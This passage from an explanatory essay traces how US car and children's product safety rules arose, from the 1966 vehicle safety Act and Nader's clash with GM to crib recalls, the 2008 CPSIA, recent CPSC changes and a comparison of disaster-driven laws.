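| After | Her heart is weak, so she tolerates blood loss badly | His fuel tank leaks and catches fire | The ambulance crew does not know first aid |

A campaign against drunk driving works only on the top left cell. If it fails with this man, it does nothing for the woman, who was sober and in her own lane. A steering column that crumples could save her however the crash began. The matrix therefore separates who was at fault from where someone could most easily have prevented the death. It doesn't rank the nine cells, so a government still needs evidence like Garrett's to choose among them.

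Some people objected that crashes were too rare to be worth designing for. Haddon replied that, by his estimate, at least one car in five would eventually be in a crash that injured an occupant, and about one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian. He pointed out that before vaccines, fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed polio virus had developed the disease, yet society had not considered polio too rare to address.

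### The government as a customer

Congress began by regulating individual car parts. A 1962 law required brake fluid to meet federal specifications, and a 1963 law did the same for seat belts but did not require carmakers to install them.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. The GSA had a year to publish its standards, and the standards took effect a year and 90 days after publication, so carmakers selling to the government had until about the end of 1966 to comply.

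No company had to comply with this law, since it could decline to sell to the government. But the law mattered because officials now had to write down what a safer car was in terms that a buyer could enforce. By October 1966 the list had grown to 26 features, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1966). In the trade press, Automotive Fleet's *Looking Ahead to Safety Action* predicted that the GSA's requirements would tend to become a minimum for everyone and a base for legislation.

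### Ribicoff, Nader and General Motors

In March 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on what the federal government was doing about traffic safety. One of his witnesses was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor who had argued in a 1959 article that manufacturers already knew how to make safer cars. Moynihan had hired a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, as a consultant.

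Nader's book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, came out that November. Its most famous target was the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM). The rear wheels of the 1960 to 1963 models could tuck under in a turn and make the car skid or roll. But Nader's larger argument, which the Cornell evidence supported, was that cars should protect people in crashes. He told Ribicoff's subcommittee in February 1966 that even careless and drunk drivers, and the people they hit, should have "a second line of defense" in a crashworthy car. He thought the car deserved priority because it was the factor people could control most, and because a safer design keeps working for as long as the car does.

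Shortly before Nader's book came out, GM had hired an attorney to investigate him, and the attorney hired private detectives. He told them that GM wanted to know about Nader's politics, drinking and sex life, and they questioned Nader's friends and relatives. The day after Nader testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a guard became suspicious and a police lieutenant asked them to leave. When Ribicoff's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told the senator that "a strong auto safety bill has been passed," although Congress had not yet voted on one.

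On March 9 GM admitted to what it called a routine investigation, and on March 22 its president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a televised hearing. The publicity turned a steady seller into a huge one. (GM settled Nader's lawsuit in 1970 for $425,000, and he promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring GM.)

President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a car safety bill on March 2, a week before GM admitted anything, so the timing doesn't quite match Sonosky's joke, which has become the usual explanation of the law. Tedlow and Hundt note that some scholars give more weight to the rising death rate, the GSA's rules and new state regulation. A federal law of some kind was probably coming anyway.

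The scandal better explains how strict the law was. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress records that Johnson's bill allowed officials to set standards but didn't require them to. Ribicoff wanted standards to be mandatory, and the Senate committee rewrote the bill with firm deadlines despite the industry's opposition. Time wrote during the Senate hearings that spring that Congress seemed ready to pass a far stricter law than anyone had expected a few months before. The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 in June, the House passed it with no votes against, and Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966.

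### What the Act required

Congress's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* defines safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents and also against unreasonable risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". Because this definition covers crashworthiness, a company could no longer answer a proposed standard by pointing out that the driver had caused the crash.

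The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum standards for the performance of new vehicles and equipment. Each standard had to meet the need for safety, be practicable, and be stated in objective terms.

A rule about steering columns shows how these tests work. Columns were spearing drivers, so the need was clear. A rule that columns must be "reasonably safe" would fail the test of objectivity, since two inspectors could disagree about the same car. One of the first standards instead allowed the column to move back no more than five inches when the car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour, which any competent laboratory can measure. *Engineering to Meet Federal Vehicle Safety Standards* (MacDonald, 1968), written for fellow engineers, discusses how carmakers could meet the standard.

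Practicability is harder to judge, especially for technology not yet in production. In their 2017 article *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that Congress wanted the agency to force companies to develop safety features they would not have pursued themselves, with cost a secondary concern.

Congress had carmakers certify their own vehicles, with a permanent label on each one, instead of copying the FDA's system of approval. Officials could inspect factories and records. A maker that issued a false certificate broke the law only if taking due care would have revealed that the certificate was false.

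The fines were weak. The penalty was up to $1,000 per vehicle, but it was capped at $400,000 for any related series of violations, so a company that sold 400,000 non-complying cars would pay at most a dollar for each. Companies had more to fear from the other remedies. A court could stop sales, and the maker had to buy back or fix any non-complying cars still with dealers.

The Act also preempted any state standard that differed from a federal one on the same aspect of performance. But injured people could still sue under state law, because under the Act, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

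The 1966 Act introduced recalls along with standards. It required a maker that discovered a safety defect to notify the first buyer by certified mail, describing the defect, the risk and how to repair it. The Secretary could order a notice if the maker did not send one. Owners still had no right to a free repair when the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Motor Vehicle Defect Remedy Act* (1973) recommended a bill to give them one. Mashaw and Harfst say that Congress added the power over defects "almost as an afterthought", because few accidents came from broken parts.

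### The first standards

Johnson chose Haddon to run the new agency, which became NHTSA in 1970. Haddon had less than five months to produce his first rules, because the Act set a deadline of January 31, 1967. Congress had made this easier by telling him to base them on existing standards.

The first set of federal standards was "based primarily" on the GSA's work, according to *An Overview of Highway and Vehicle Safety Research* (Wolf, 1968), though not every one of the GSA's 26 requirements became a separate federal standard. NHTSA later traced one paragraph of its rule on car interiors to a notice published in July 1966, two months before the Act became law. Robert Brenner, the agency's acting director, told Congress that a standard for seat belt assemblies took effect in March 1967, another 20 standards on January 1, 1968, and one more that April (Brenner, 1969, *Testimony of Robert Brenner*).

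The first rules covered parts such as steering columns, windshields, door locks, belts and tires. Although the Act called for performance standards, Mashaw and Harfst regard these rules as essentially design standards, because they dealt with one known component at a time. The 30-mile-per-hour crash test shows that not all of them were design standards.

Some of the technology was already on sale. Three of the four big American makers had introduced energy-absorbing steering columns in the fall of 1966. Haddon, who was promoting his own program, cited preliminary research suggesting that these columns cut drivers' injuries and deaths by 70% to 80%.

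The list included no standard for stability and handling. Brenner told Congress that the agency had not yet issued one because the technical problems were much harder. The Corvair's most notorious fault had helped to inspire the law, but the standards did not yet address it. They also did little for pedestrians. Haddon had asked designers to think about what sort of car they would choose to be hit by, but the crash standards he listed for cars mainly protected the people inside. Saylor argues in *The Road to Transportation Justice* that regulators have kept that bias towards the buyer ever since.

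### How the industry came round

The car companies had first offered to police themselves. In the spring of 1966, Ford vice president John Bugas, speaking for the manufacturers, proposed a safety board of four car company presidents and an outside chairman. Congress wasn't interested. According to Time's *Autos Set for Safety*, the industry supported the law only when it saw that it was losing, and then on condition that the government was "reasonable" about the standards. Bugas eventually called the bill "constructive legislation".

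That truce barely lasted until the government published its proposals in December. Henry Ford II called many of them unreasonable and said "we'll have to close down" if the company could not meet them, according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site. Chrysler's chairman, Lynn Townsend, also warned of plant closures, according to Papers Past's *Safety Standards May Close Plants*. The threats rested on a fair complaint about time. The proposals were to apply to cars made after September 1, 1967, and the companies had already designed those cars and were ordering the tools to build them.

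The government moved the date to January 1, 1968. No wave of closures followed, and by October 1967 most of the proposals were going into the 1968 models, according to The Press' *Safety in Motoring* (1967). Nader recalls in his foreword that about ten years later Henry Ford II conceded on television that federal rules had made cars safer.

The car companies had lost the fight against the law, and two other things probably made it easier for them to accept. The first standards mostly required features that engineers already knew how to build, and a single federal rule spared carmakers from having to meet a different one in every state.

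One drawback of the change was that the GSA stopped setting standards ahead of the market. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that it resume setting advanced standards for government cars, so that the regulator could learn from them before imposing them on everyone.

Enforcement had barely begun by then. Brenner admitted in March 1969 that the agency's checks on whether new cars met the standards had been "little more than a token effort". In the same two and a half years, makers had sent out defect notices covering more than 11.2 million vehicles, and they generally repaired the cars even though the law did not require it.

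## How did children's products come to be tested before sale?

A company that wants to sell a crib in the United States must first pay an outside laboratory to test it. Congress imposed that requirement only in 2008. Between 1960 and 1973, the government banned some dangerous products, set standards for others, and created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to enforce those bans and standards. In 1981, Congress told the CPSC to rely on industry's own standards wherever they were adequate, and the agency must still do so for most products.

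### Bans, bottle caps and a new agency

Congress started with labels, as it had for medicines in 1906. A 1960 law required warnings on hazardous household substances. Toddlers can't read warnings, so in 1966 Congress let the government ban toys that contained those substances, and in 1969 it extended that power to toys that could cut, burn or shock a child.

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 dealt with products that were not defective. Aspirin is useful to an adult but can kill a small child who swallows a bottle of it, so the law let the government regulate the packaging. The resulting rule is a performance standard, tested on a panel of children aged about four. The children get five minutes to open a package, then an adult shows them how, and they get five more minutes. The package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it before the demonstration, at least 80% still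 have not opened it at the end, and most adults can open it.

Several agencies enforced these laws, and no federal safety law covered most other household goods. In 1972 Congress created the CPSC, made it responsible for the older laws and gave it new powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* describes. The agency could write standards for almost anything people use at home. It could ban a product if no feasible standard would make it safe enough, and order a recall after a hearing. Companies that learned of a serious hazard had to report it. In 1973, one of the agency's early rules limited the gap between crib slats to two and three-eighths inches, so that a baby's body could not slip through and leave the child hanging by the head.

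None of this required anybody except the maker to test a product before selling it.

### Did the caps save lives?

Researchers have rarely measured the effect of a product rule, but they have done so for child-resistant packaging, which has been required for oral prescription drugs since 1974. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, used a regression on annual national data from 1964 to 1992 to estimate how the death rate of children under five from swallowing these drugs changed once the rule applied. He controlled for changes in the quantity of pills in American homes and for the general decline in the deadliness of childhood accidents.

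He estimated that the caps had cut the death rate by up to 1.4 per million children, to 45% below the rate he would have expected without them. With about 17 million children under five, that is about 24 fewer deaths a year, or about 460 in total by 1992.

Rodgers, like Peltzman in his study of new drugs, may have credited the rule with the effects of other changes, since doctors were probably getting better at treating poisoning over the same years. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that safety caps made parents careless, and he found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings that he could attribute to the caps. But Rodgers had many more years of data, and he counted deaths, which hospitals and coroners record more reliably than swallowed pills. The caps probably saved hundreds of children, even if the estimate of 460 is too high.

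### Why the CPSC stopped writing many rules

In 1981, the first year of the Reagan administration, Congress amended the Act to make the CPSC defer to a voluntary standard if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply with it. Otherwise, the agency may write its own rule, but Congress made doing so much harder. The agency must publish an analysis of the rule's costs and benefits, explain why it rejected the alternatives, and find that the rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. A company can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which will uphold it only if substantial evidence supports those findings.

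By 2018 the CPSC had issued about 40 safety rules and bans under its main statute, most of them before the 1981 amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Writing a rule can take many years. The agency formally began work on a standard for table saw blade injuries in 2011 and gave up in 2025 without finishing it.

There are reasonable arguments for deferring to voluntary standards. Makers usually know their products better than officials do, and a voluntary standard costs the government little. Consumer advocates and CPSC engineers can join the committees that write the standards at bodies such as ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for many industries. But companies can ignore a voluntary standard, and the committee writing it needs broad agreement, which can also take years.

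The CPSC also shrank, from nearly 1,000 employees in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. This small agency seldom wrote rules and relied heavily on recalls.

### The recall of the Travel-Lite crib

Kolcraft Enterprises made the Playskool Travel-Lite, a portable crib, from 1990 to 1992. An adult set it up by turning a dial at each end until the top rails locked. If the rails came unlocked, the crib folded in the middle and the rails formed a V that could close on a child's neck.

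The CPSC asked Kolcraft for its test data. Online Ethics Center's *Playskool Travel-Lite Crib (Part B)* reports the company's answer. Kolcraft said its designers had checked whether a child could fold the crib by accident, and had compared the result with a federal test for the twisting force of a child aged three to eight. The test used 4 inch-pounds, and the crib's rails needed 15 to 20. The company could produce no records of this. (An outside laboratory would at least have had to write its results down.)

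By February 1993 three babies had died, and Kolcraft and the CPSC began a recall. The crib had been off the shelves for almost a year, and Kolcraft had never included a registration card, so it did not know who owned the 11,600 cribs it had sold. It mailed shops a small black-and-white poster before the CPSC's staff could review it. The poster did not mention Playskool, the brand on the crib. After the staff objected, Kolcraft agreed to write to about 26,000 pediatricians. JC Penney could contact its catalog customers directly, but most other shops had no list of buyers.

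In July 1995 a ten-month-old boy in Indianapolis became the fourth child to die. By June 1996 the company could account for 2,736 cribs, and nobody knew what had happened to the other 76%. The CPSC closed the file, noting that returns had stopped and that it had no recent reports of injuries.

On May 12, 1998, a Travel-Lite portable crib strangled 16-month-old Danny Keysar during a nap at his childcare provider's home in Chicago. State welfare workers had inspected and approved the home eight days earlier, as E. Marla Felcher, a friend of the family, reported in Mother Jones. Danny's parents, Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar, learned only after his death that the crib had been recalled five years earlier. A baby in New Jersey died in another Travel-Lite that August. In November the makers doubled their reward for a returned crib to $120, according to the CPSC's *Kolcraft, Playskool Double Reward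 for Return of Recalled Portable Cribs* (1998).

The company had admitted the hazard, the government had announced it, and owners could get a refund. But families often pass a crib on when their baby outgrows it, to a cousin, a childcare provider or a buyer at a garage sale, and the new owner may never hear of the recall. The original buyers were the easiest people to find, and by 1993 many of them no longer had the crib.

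The Travel-Lite was also a small part of the problem. *Danny's Story*, published by Kids In Danger, the organization his parents founded, reports more than 1.5 million portable cribs with a similar design and at least 19 deaths. Another maker, Draco, had gone out of business by 1998, so the CPSC could only advise owners to destroy the company's 13,000 cribs. Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay for the harm they do applies to recalls as well as lawsuits. Manufacturers had already found a better design. By 1998 new play yards had top rails that locked automatically, according to the CPSC.

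### The toy recalls of 2007

Kids In Danger wanted the government to stop dangerous products before they reached stores. Congress took up the idea after 2007, which newspapers called the "Year of the Recall". That June, RC2 Corporation recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden trains and accessories because their paint contained lead, which damages children's brains. In August, Mattel recalled nearly a million Fisher-Price toys sold in the United States, also because of lead paint. Less than two weeks later it recalled about 9.5 million more toys, mainly because small, powerful magnets could come loose. If a child swallows two of these magnets, they can pull together through the walls of the bowel and tear it.

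Lead paint on toys had been illegal since the 1970s, but the rule required no check before sale. Higher penalties alone would still have left compliance to each company's own diligence, often at the far end of a supply chain in China. According to a Senate report on the reform bill, makers of children's products either certified their own goods or did not certify them at all.

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA) passed the House 424 to 1 and the Senate 89 to 3, and President George W. Bush signed it on August 14, 2008.

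### Lowering the lead limit

The paint limit fell from 600 parts per million to 90. The U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (2008) also set a new limit on lead in the material underneath, for products meant mainly for children aged 12 or younger:

| From | Lead allowed in any part a child can reach | In a 10-gram part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2009 | 600 parts per million | 6 milligrams |
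| August 2009 | 300 parts per million | 3 milligrams |
| August 2011 | 100 parts per million | 1 milligram |

The stages gave companies time to find cleaner materials, but companies could not easily delay the last one. The CPSC could relax the limit of 100 only if it found, after a hearing, that the limit was not technologically feasible for that type of product. Under the Act, a limit is feasible if a product that meets it is already on sale in the same category. The limit still applied while the agency considered a company's request for an exemption. The CPSC must review the limit at least every five years, and can lower it but not raise it.

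The CPSC's lawyers concluded that shops could not sell old stock that exceeded a new limit. This was much tougher than NHTSA's approach to car seats, which exempts old stock. It cleared toys over the limit from the shelves faster, but left some companies with goods they could no longer sell, even though the goods had been legal when they made them.

### How the testing works

Third-party testing applies to each mandatory rule for children's products separately, in five steps:

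1. The CPSC publishes the requirements a laboratory must meet to test for a particular rule, such as the lead paint limit.
2. The CPSC, or an independent body it has chosen, accredits laboratories, and the agency lists them on its website.
3. The manufacturer or importer sends samples to one of these laboratories. This applies to goods made more than 90 days after the CPSC publishes the requirements.
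4. If the samples pass, the company issues a certificate naming the laboratory and the rules it tested for. The certificate travels with the shipment.
5. The company tests again from time to time, and whenever it makes a material change to the design, the manufacturing process or the source of its parts.

The CPSC began with the hazards it already had rules for. Testing for lead paint applied to products made after December 21, 2008, and testing of cribs and pacifiers followed a month later.

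A small agency can cover a large number of toys because officials do not review the test results before sale. The system therefore depends on the honesty of laboratories that the makers choose and pay. To guard against dishonest testing, Congress allowed the CPSC to withdraw a laboratory's accreditation if a manufacturer has exerted undue influence on it. A company may use its own laboratory only if the CPSC finds that the laboratory protects children at least as well as an outside one and is insulated from pressure. A company is still responsible for a batch that breaks the rule, even if the samples it had tested passed.

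### Small makers and the 2011 changes

The cost of testing a design hardly depends on how many copies a company sells. If a laboratory charges $500 to test a wooden train, a factory that makes 500,000 pays a tenth of a cent per train, while a woodworker who makes 50 pays $10 per train. The woodworker may also make 20 designs and have to pay for a test of each.

Small manufacturers and thrift stores complained loudly, and many did not know which rules applied to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* (2009) describes the confusion. Thrift stores did not have to test anything, because manufacturers and importers were responsible for certification. But the stores were liable if they sold a used toy that exceeded the lead limit, and they had no cheap way to check.

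In February 2009 the CPSC suspended for a year its enforcement of testing and certification for lead in materials, phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) and the new toy standard. It kept the testing rules already in force, including those for lead paint and cribs. It had no power to suspend the limits themselves, and state attorneys general could still sue.

Congress gave more lasting relief in August 2011, in Public Law 112-28. The law applied the final lead limit only to goods made after the limit took effect, and it exempted most used children's products from the lead limits. It also exempted ordinary books from third-party testing. A company with up to $1 million in annual sales could register as a small-batch manufacturer and skip outside testing for products it made in runs of up to 7,500, although they still had to meet the limits. This exemption did not cover the most dangerous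 categories, such as lead paint, small parts, cribs and pacifiers.

The complaints were largely justified. A uniform testing requirement is a much heavier burden on a workshop than on Mattel, and the 2007 recalls had mostly involved large companies. Congress changed the law but kept its main principle. Three years after the CPSIA passed, outside laboratories were still testing almost all the toys children played with.

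### Section 104

The CPSIA's other main change was to turn voluntary standards into law. For toys, Congress did this directly, by making most of ASTM's toy standard mandatory 180 days after the Act passed.

Products such as cribs, strollers and high chairs came under section 104, which Congress named after Danny Keysar. The CPSC had to examine the voluntary standard for each product type with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent engineers. It then had to issue a mandatory standard that was substantially the same, or stricter if that would further reduce injuries. Congress required the agency to do this for at least two product types every six months. It also let the agency use ordinary federal rulemaking, without the extra findings Congress had demanded in 1981.

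As with the first car standards, the regulator could move quickly because it had existing requirements to copy. Those requirements were one useful result of the years of deference to industry.

A mandatory standard can go out of date while the industry's version improves. The CPSIA therefore included an automatic update for the toy standard. When ASTM notifies the CPSC of a revision, the new version becomes law 180 days later unless the agency objects within 90 days that the revision does not make the product safer. The 2011 law applied the same procedure to infant products, and the CPSC updated the standard for full-size cribs this way in 2019.

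As under the 1938 drug law, approval is the default if the regulator does not act, but here it applies to a standard instead of a product, which is usually safer. However, a committee with many manufacturers on it could weaken a standard while the CPSC was too busy, or had too few commissioners, to object.

Section 104 also addressed the circumstances of Danny's death. Makers of infant products must include a postage-paid registration card, attached so that a parent has to handle it, and keep the names of people who return it for at least six years. Congress also made it illegal for childcare providers, hotels and second-hand dealers to supply a crib that did not meet the new standard, however old the crib was.

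### The end of the drop-side crib

Drop-side cribs were a familiar design, with one side that slid down so that a parent could lift the baby without bending far. As the hardware wore out, a corner of that side could come loose, and a baby could roll into the gap and suffocate against the mattress or catch its neck in the opening above. Some parents attached the side incorrectly because the instructions were confusing, and some parents' repairs failed.

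In May 2010 the CPSC (2010) said it knew of 32 deaths since January 2000 that involved a side coming loose, and 14 more that may have. Companies had recalled more than 7 million drop-side cribs in five years. These recalls had the same weakness as Kolcraft's, but on a scale hundreds of times larger.

ASTM's new voluntary standard excluded drop-side cribs, and by June 2010 many manufacturers had stopped selling them or planned to. The CPSC then used section 104 to make the change binding. From June 28, 2011, no company could make or sell a traditional drop-side crib, and every new crib had to pass tougher tests of its slats, mattress supports and hardware. The agency had recalled more than 11 million cribs of all kinds since 2007, after reports of 3,584 incidents and 153 deaths, according to Claims Journal. Childcare centers and hotels had until December 28, 2012 to replace their cribs.

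The standard combined performance tests with a design rule that banned the drop side. Performance tests alone might have let a company keep the drop side by building it more strongly, but the main problems appeared after years of use, when screws had loosened and plastic had become brittle. Laboratories can imitate wear but not every repair a parent might attempt, so a ban was simpler.

Families could keep the drop-side cribs they already owned.

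### Has the crib standard worked?

Testing before sale has probably made cribs safer, but the death counts can't prove it. *Injuries and Deaths Associated with Nursery Products* (Yang, 2024), a report by CPSC staff, lists 126 deaths associated with cribs or crib mattresses from 2019 to 2021. About 67% of them involved pillows, blankets or other clutter that suffocated the baby. Only about 9%, or about 11 deaths over the three years, came from faults in the crib itself, such as broken parts, bad repairs or an ill-fitting mattress. Some of those 11 happened in old, second-hand or recalled cribs.

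Before the ban, the CPSC had found about three deaths a year from loose drop sides, or more than four if all the uncertain cases count. This figure isn't comparable with the later one, which covers every fault in every type of crib. Both are incomplete, because the CPSC relies on death certificates and on reports that people happen to send. Its staff strongly discourage inferring a trend from changes between years.

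The injury figures are no better for this purpose. The CPSC estimates injuries from a sample of hospital emergency rooms (NEISS). Its 2023 estimate for all nursery products was 60,400, but the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from 41,300 to 79,500, so a real fall of a fifth might not show up in the estimates. The 2023 figure also can't be compared with the 77,900 injuries estimated for 2012, because the agency has since stopped counting cases in which the product was incidental, such as a bee stinging a child in a stroller.

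The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Paternalism and Product Safety* argues from the agency's own data that misuse causes far more infant deaths and injuries than faulty products do. The foundation is a law firm that opposes much federal regulation, but it is right about cribs. A rule about hardware cannot stop a parent from putting a quilt over a newborn. That doesn't make the hardware rule a mistake, because we would also expect few deaths from broken cribs if the rule had worked. The line between misuse and bad design is not always clear, either. Yang counted 38 deaths in inclined infant sleepers, which are reclining seats that parents used as beds because companies sold them as beds. Many of the babies had rolled over or slumped with their chins on their chests. Congress later banned the product.

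For the caps, Rodgers had 29 years of death rates for a well-defined cause and a clear start date for the rule. A good study of cribs would need similar data, such as deaths from structural failure alone, divided by the number of cribs of each age in use. The CPSC does not publish those figures.

### The CPSC in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump fired the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency that runs this system. Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. had voted that day to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, out of the agency's headquarters, where the team intended to fire staff. The 1972 Act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and a federal judge reinstated all three. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in another case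 that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and in September an appeals court upheld the commissioners' firings. The judge closed their case on November 30, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

The Commission also lost the quorum it needs for formal votes. It regained one on September 8, 2026, when a second new commissioner took office alongside the acting chairman, Peter Feldman.

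In August 2025 the CPSC (2025) withdrew six proposals, including the table saw standard and one from 2009 for recreational off-road vehicles. Feldman said the agency would not waste limited resources on rules that reduced consumer choice. The agency also moved to repeal a 1950s refrigerator safety rule, saying nobody had made the models in question for over 50 years. In September 2026 it removed further provisions, such as an interim standard for bicycle helmets made before April 1999. The CPSC (2026) said existing protections were unchanged, which seems right for the September 2026 round.

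The agency also made a less visible change that may matter more. It rescinded its guidance on the value of a statistical life, the dollar figure economists use for preventing one death, saying the guidance inflated the benefits of regulation. Under the 1981 amendments, the CPSC must show that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. A rule that costs $100 million a year and prevents 10 deaths would break even if the agency valued each death prevented at $10 million, but at $7 million its benefits would be only $70 million. A lower figure would make it harder for future commissions to justify new rules.

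None of these changes touched the crib standard or third-party testing. Congress wrote the testing requirement and the toy standard into the statute, so commissioners cannot repeal them, and manufacturers pay for the laboratories. But the CPSC still needs staff to inspect shipments, catch false certificates, audit laboratories and investigate deaths. It had about 560 employees in 2017. After more than a year of cuts, former employees fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

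Feldman describes the same period very differently, claiming "unprecedented enforcement results" and a "record-setting" performance in the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The agency recalled 145 baby and children's products in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2015, according to Deseret News (2026). But the rise could mean that inspectors are catching more bad products or that online marketplaces are selling more of them, and the newspaper mentions both explanations. It doesn't report how many of the recalled products were returned, and if returns are ignored, even the 1993 recall of the Travel-Lite counts as a success.

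## Were disasters enough to change the law?

Many people believe that safety laws follow disasters. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, describe this view as common among scholars of regulation and examine it using the 1938 drug law. The simplest version is that a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public gets angry and politicians pass rules. Critics of regulation often accept this account too. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, an article on why drug development is inefficient, calls the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic".

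Deaths clearly mattered, but they alone don't explain why the laws came when they did, or why Congress set rules before sale instead of just raising fines. Babies were dying in Travel-Lite cribs 15 years before Congress required outside testing, and cars were killing tens of thousands of people a year long before Congress regulated their design.

### Problems, solutions and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon developed one such explanation by interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that mostly run separately. Officials and the public worry about problems, specialists work on solutions (often for years and before anyone has asked for them), and elections, lobbying and public mood determine what Congress is willing to do. A law becomes possible when somebody joins all three during a short "window of opportunity".

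The 1966 car safety law fits this well. The death rate had stopped falling, the government's purchasing agency (the GSA) had a list of safety features, and GM had just embarrassed itself by investigating Ralph Nader. Without the GSA's list, senators could have been just as angry with GM but would have had little to put in a law.

According to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), Kingdon thought a policy window could open either when a statistic got worse or when a "focusing event" drew attention to a problem. Kingdon used that term loosely, for disasters, for symbols that suddenly catch on and for a politician's own experiences. Birkland limits it to disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as a rare, harmful event that hits a particular place or group and that officials and the public learn of at the same time.

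Elixir Sulfanilamide meets all of those conditions. Road deaths don't, because they are common and spread over the whole country. GM's use of detectives doesn't either, because it injured nobody, although it became a symbol of how the company treated its critics.

Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell how much they mattered until afterwards. In his earlier work he looked for effects in the two years after an event. He now puts less weight on the event itself, because people on every side of a dispute attach their own meaning to it and propose the solution they already favored. Opponents can also delay the debate until the alarm fades and legislators start to notice what the remedy would cost.

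### What the elixir changed

The 1938 law is a good test because Cavers, one of its drafters, left a detailed record of the five years before it passed. He thought there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some new law, but it was unclear how weak that law would be.

Food and drug companies, which operated in nearly every congressional district, opposed the bill, as did publishers, who feared losing advertising. As far as Cavers could find, the New York Times put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to stop the FDA from making more than one seizure of a misbranded product at a time, unless the product was imminently dangerous. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police even those advertisements that affected health.

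Then the elixir killed more than 100 people in the autumn of 1937. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and moving the bill through Congress. Cavers's record supports the first claim better than the second. The House took no action on the bill in a special session that fall. Copeland's separate proposal on new drugs passed the Senate without debate, but the industry kept winning on other issues. In March 1938 the Senate accepted a law that left food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had lobbied hard to keep it. On June 1 the House passed a provision that would have let any of more than 80 district courts block an FDA regulation nationwide. Apple growers had sought it because they were worried about limits on pesticide residue. Negotiators from the two houses softened the provision.

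So the deaths changed the section on new drugs and little else. Without them, Congress would probably still have replaced the 1906 Act within a few years, but with a law that let the FDA seize a dangerous drug only after it went on sale.

Officials also influenced what the public thought had happened. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Keith Whittington's Reason Foundation review of Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, describes how newspapers first played the story down as one about Black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease. That was misleading, because doctors had given the medicine to all sorts of patients, many of them children. Coverage changed after Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking it for a sore throat. FDA officials took reporters along as they hunted for bottles, and argued that the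 country needed a licensing system for new drugs. The government already ran one for vaccines and antitoxins, which Congress created in 1902 after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis.

According to Whittington, Carpenter thinks FDA officials built their own power by taking opportunities like this one. That fits the 1937 publicity very well but the statute less well, because the officials had asked for a licensing requirement and Congress gave them a filing requirement with a deadline.

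These laws were more deliberate than the word "panic" suggests. Lawmakers had been debating the 1938 drug bill since 1933, and the section they added after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths addressed the failure that had caused them. Even the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work, which had little to do with thalidomide, came out of Senator Kefauver's earlier hearings.

### Seven cases compared

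The table compares the two drug cases with the car law and four later events. The last column shows the time from when the story became national news to the president's signature, rounded to the nearest month.

| Event | Bill under way beforehand? | Could someone write the fix as a rule? | Who pushed | Main result | Months to law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes, but with no check before sale | Yes, a safety test | FDA officials, Copeland, women's groups | Filing before sale | 8 |
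| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes, on prices and effectiveness | Yes, controlled trials | Senator Kefauver, the press | Premarket approval | 3 |
| Car deaths and the GM scandal, 1966 | Yes, by a week | Yes, from the GSA's list | Senator Ribicoff, Nader | Design mandates, plus defect notices | 6 |
| Firestone tires, 2000 | No | Partly, through better tire tests | Committee chairmen, reporters, consumer groups | Reporting duty, plus orders to write tire rules | 3 |
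| Vioxx, 2004 | No | Partly, since approval already existed | Senator Grassley, an FDA scientist | Power to order studies and new labels after sale | 36 |
| Lead paint and magnets in toys, 2007 | Yes, on lead and on infant products | Yes, lead limits and an industry standard | Parents, consumer groups, states, toy makers | Design mandates and third-party testing | 14 |
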